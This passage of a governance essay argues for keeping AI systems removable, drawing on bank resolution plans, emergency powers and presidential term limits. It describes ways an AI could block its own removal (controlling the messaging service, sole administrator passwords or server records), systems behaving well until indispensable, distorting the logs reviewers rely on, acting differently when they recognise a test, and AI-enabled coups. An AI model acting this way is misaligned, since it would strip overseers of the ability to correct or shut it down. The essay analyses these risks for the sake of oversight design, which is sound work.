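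A week later the Swiss authorities faced the same choice over Credit Suisse, a much larger bank. They had a resolution plan for it but instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees. The finance minister said that using the plan would have risked an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the main economies, later described the plan as an executable alternative. If that is right, officials had a workable plan and still thought it too risky to use.

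The plans had some use. American regulators did close the bank, its shareholders lost their investment, and customers could access their money on Monday. But a written plan makes removal easier only if people can carry it out as fast as the crisis moves and believe that it will hold, and both are hard to establish on paper.

A hospital could rehearse a shutdown by running its purchasing without AI for one day each quarter, with ordinary staff and no special notice, and recording what went wrong. Rehearsals would keep staff in practice and let the hospital measure the disruption a halt causes instead of guessing. If practice also makes a halt less disruptive, a smaller chance of harm is enough to justify one. However, a single day is a weak test of a month-long outage, and a fallback that relies on another AI model may share the fault that made the halt necessary.

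Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each site where a halt is possible, together with safeguards for when the stop fails, including fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Perez reasons that failure is normal in complex, tightly coupled systems and should be planned for.

An operator that alternated between two AI suppliers would practice removing a system as part of its ordinary work. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that a ban on consecutive presidential terms may protect democracy better than a lifetime limit, partly because it gives rival political forces time to grow. Alternating suppliers would have the same benefit, since neither could become the only one able to do the work. The paper's other reason is that presidents more readily accept leaving office when they may return. Experiments have not settled whether AI models likewise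 accept removal more readily when they may return.

### A removal procedure that the incumbent cannot block

Congress meant to keep the power to end national emergencies. The 1976 law let majorities in both chambers end one without the president's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that procedures of this type were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, a majority Diamond calls effectively insurmountable.

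In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the measure. The House of Representatives then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, about 58 per cent, short of the two-thirds it needed. The Brennan Center records that the emergency ended only in January 2021, on the next president's first day, and that Trump reinstated it four years later. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but the president was willing to sign. A majority is enough when the incumbent agrees, but the procedure matters least in that case.

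An AI system has no formal veto over its removal, but it might be able to block it in practice. It may run the messaging service that carries the removal order, hold the only administrator password, or hold the only record of which servers are in use. An operator can check for this by listing each step of a removal and asking whether the system could refuse or delay it. Petrie's suggestion that several independent parties hold the licensing keys protects against one person blocking a removal by controlling the procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act keeps an order in force while the company contests it, so that the company can't block a removal by objecting.

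Even a removal procedure that the incumbent cannot interfere with may fail because of the incumbent's supporters. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again, and a referendum approved the change almost unanimously. It is doubtful how freely they gave that support, but a sufficiently popular incumbent can pass nearly any test of consent. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after complaints from a far smaller share of its users.

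### Whether the rules need an off-switch anyway

A rule cannot by itself restrain a system that is able to ignore it. If an agent keeps running after its permission expires, someone has to switch it off, and all the same doubts about off-switches apply. Critics can fairly say that preventive constraints only shift the problem to enforcement.

Term limits partly test whether rules can keep a system removable, because no mechanism automatically removes a president who commands an army. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* reports that none of the presidents who tried to stay on since 2000 ignored the constitution outright, although nine leaders had done so between 1870 and 1993. Even rulers who cared little for other rights sought a constitutional amendment or a favourable court ruling. Those who failed did so mostly because of popular resistance. In Zambia, President Frederick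 Chiluba abandoned an amendment the day before its introduction in parliament because he realised it might be defeated.

The limit itself helped the resistance, because anyone can tell that a term has ended, and opponents do not have to agree on whether the president has governed badly. An expiry date for an AI agent could work the same way. The companies that supply its electricity, computing and accounts could each cut it off after that date without having to establish that it was dangerous. They would have to know the date and be willing to act on it, and they could not stop an agent that no longer needed any of them. Two-thirds of the presidents' attempts succeeded, so this kind of enforcement is not dependable.

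Timing is the stronger answer to the critics. If the ministry had reviewed its system after the third task, a halt would have cost $30 million, and a 15 per cent chance of the $200 million harm would have justified removal. After the twentieth, even certain harm would not have justified it. The critics are right that the rules depend on a working off-switch in both cases, but using it after the third task is almost routine. A stop ordered that early is much more likely to succeed because the staff still remember how to do the work and the system has had little opportunity to collect passwords or make itself hard to find.

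One weakness of acting early is that officials have little evidence about the system after three tasks, and few could show that the chance of harm was as high as 15 per cent. A system that behaved well until it became indispensable would pass every early review. Only rules that apply without evidence of danger would help in that case, such as a cap on how many tasks one system may perform or a requirement to keep a working fallback.

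### Removal as a weapon, and removal by mistake

Making AI systems easy to remove gives power to whoever does the removing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems that had taken over their work might comply. The paper's main concerns are systems built to be loyal to an institution's leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to the most capable models.

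A head of government with sole power to remove AI systems could withdraw each one that refused an unlawful order until one complied. A corrigible system can refuse to help with a coup and still accept being shut down, but its refusal achieves little if the person it refused then chooses its replacement. Different people should therefore hold the powers to remove a system and to choose its replacement. Davidson and colleagues also want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI for coups, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several parties.

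Abuse of emergency powers can look ordinary. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many emergency orders as any of his predecessors this century had issued in a whole presidency, not counting orders under the economic sanctions law. Diamond argues that Trump's energy emergency was a way to get around environmental laws, since the administration was obstructing wind power at the same time. An official with an emergency power to halt AI could use it against systems that a newspaper or an opposition party relied on.

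One safeguard is to make a removal order expire unless an independent body confirms it. Whether the system should stay off while the reviewers are still deciding depends on which default is safer. A system suspected of trying to escape should stay off, but one running an opposition party's campaign should come back on.

Honest reviewers will also remove useful systems by mistake. Imagine 1,000 systems, ten of them unwanted. Every quarter, reviewers refuse half of the unwanted systems and 5 per cent of the useful ones. After a year, fewer than one of the ten unwanted systems remains on average, but reviewers have also removed about 184 of the 990 useful ones. With one review a year, they remove only about 50 useful systems, but five unwanted ones remain. The right interval depends on what a bad system could do between reviews, so it should not be the same for every AI system. Appeals and an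 orderly handover, like the one Texas arranged for its lottery, reduce the harm from a mistaken refusal.

### Where officeholders are a poor guide

A president holds one office in one country, and everyone can see when the president leaves it. But a model can be removed from one deployment while copies keep running in a hundred others. A rule that covers only one deployment, as most expiry dates would, does not affect those copies.

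Presidents also move slowly. Their terms generally last four to seven years, and a constitutional amendment takes weeks or months of public petitions and votes, which gives opponents time to organise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, produced more than 17,000 recorded events at Hugging Face in a weekend, a rate of about 750,000 a quarter. A quarterly review comes very late for agents working at that pace, so automatic limits have to restrain them between reviews.

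The most serious difference is in the evidence available. Politicians mislead the public, but journalists and rivals can see much of what they do. Reviewers of an AI system depend on logs, test results and summaries, some of which the system may have written, and they may use another model to read them. In the example of quarterly renewal, suppose reviewers would grant half of the applications if they saw an accurate record. If a distorted record raises that to 95 per cent, the unwanted system's chance of passing all four reviews in a year rises from 6 to 81 per cent. This could happen even if the reviewers were wholly independent, so the separation has to extend to whoever collects the evidence.

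Some differences make AI easier to remove. An operator can store a retired model and bring it back if the decision was wrong. Before deciding on renewal, the operator can also run copies of the model through the same situation thousands of times, which no electorate can do with a candidate. The value of those trials depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.
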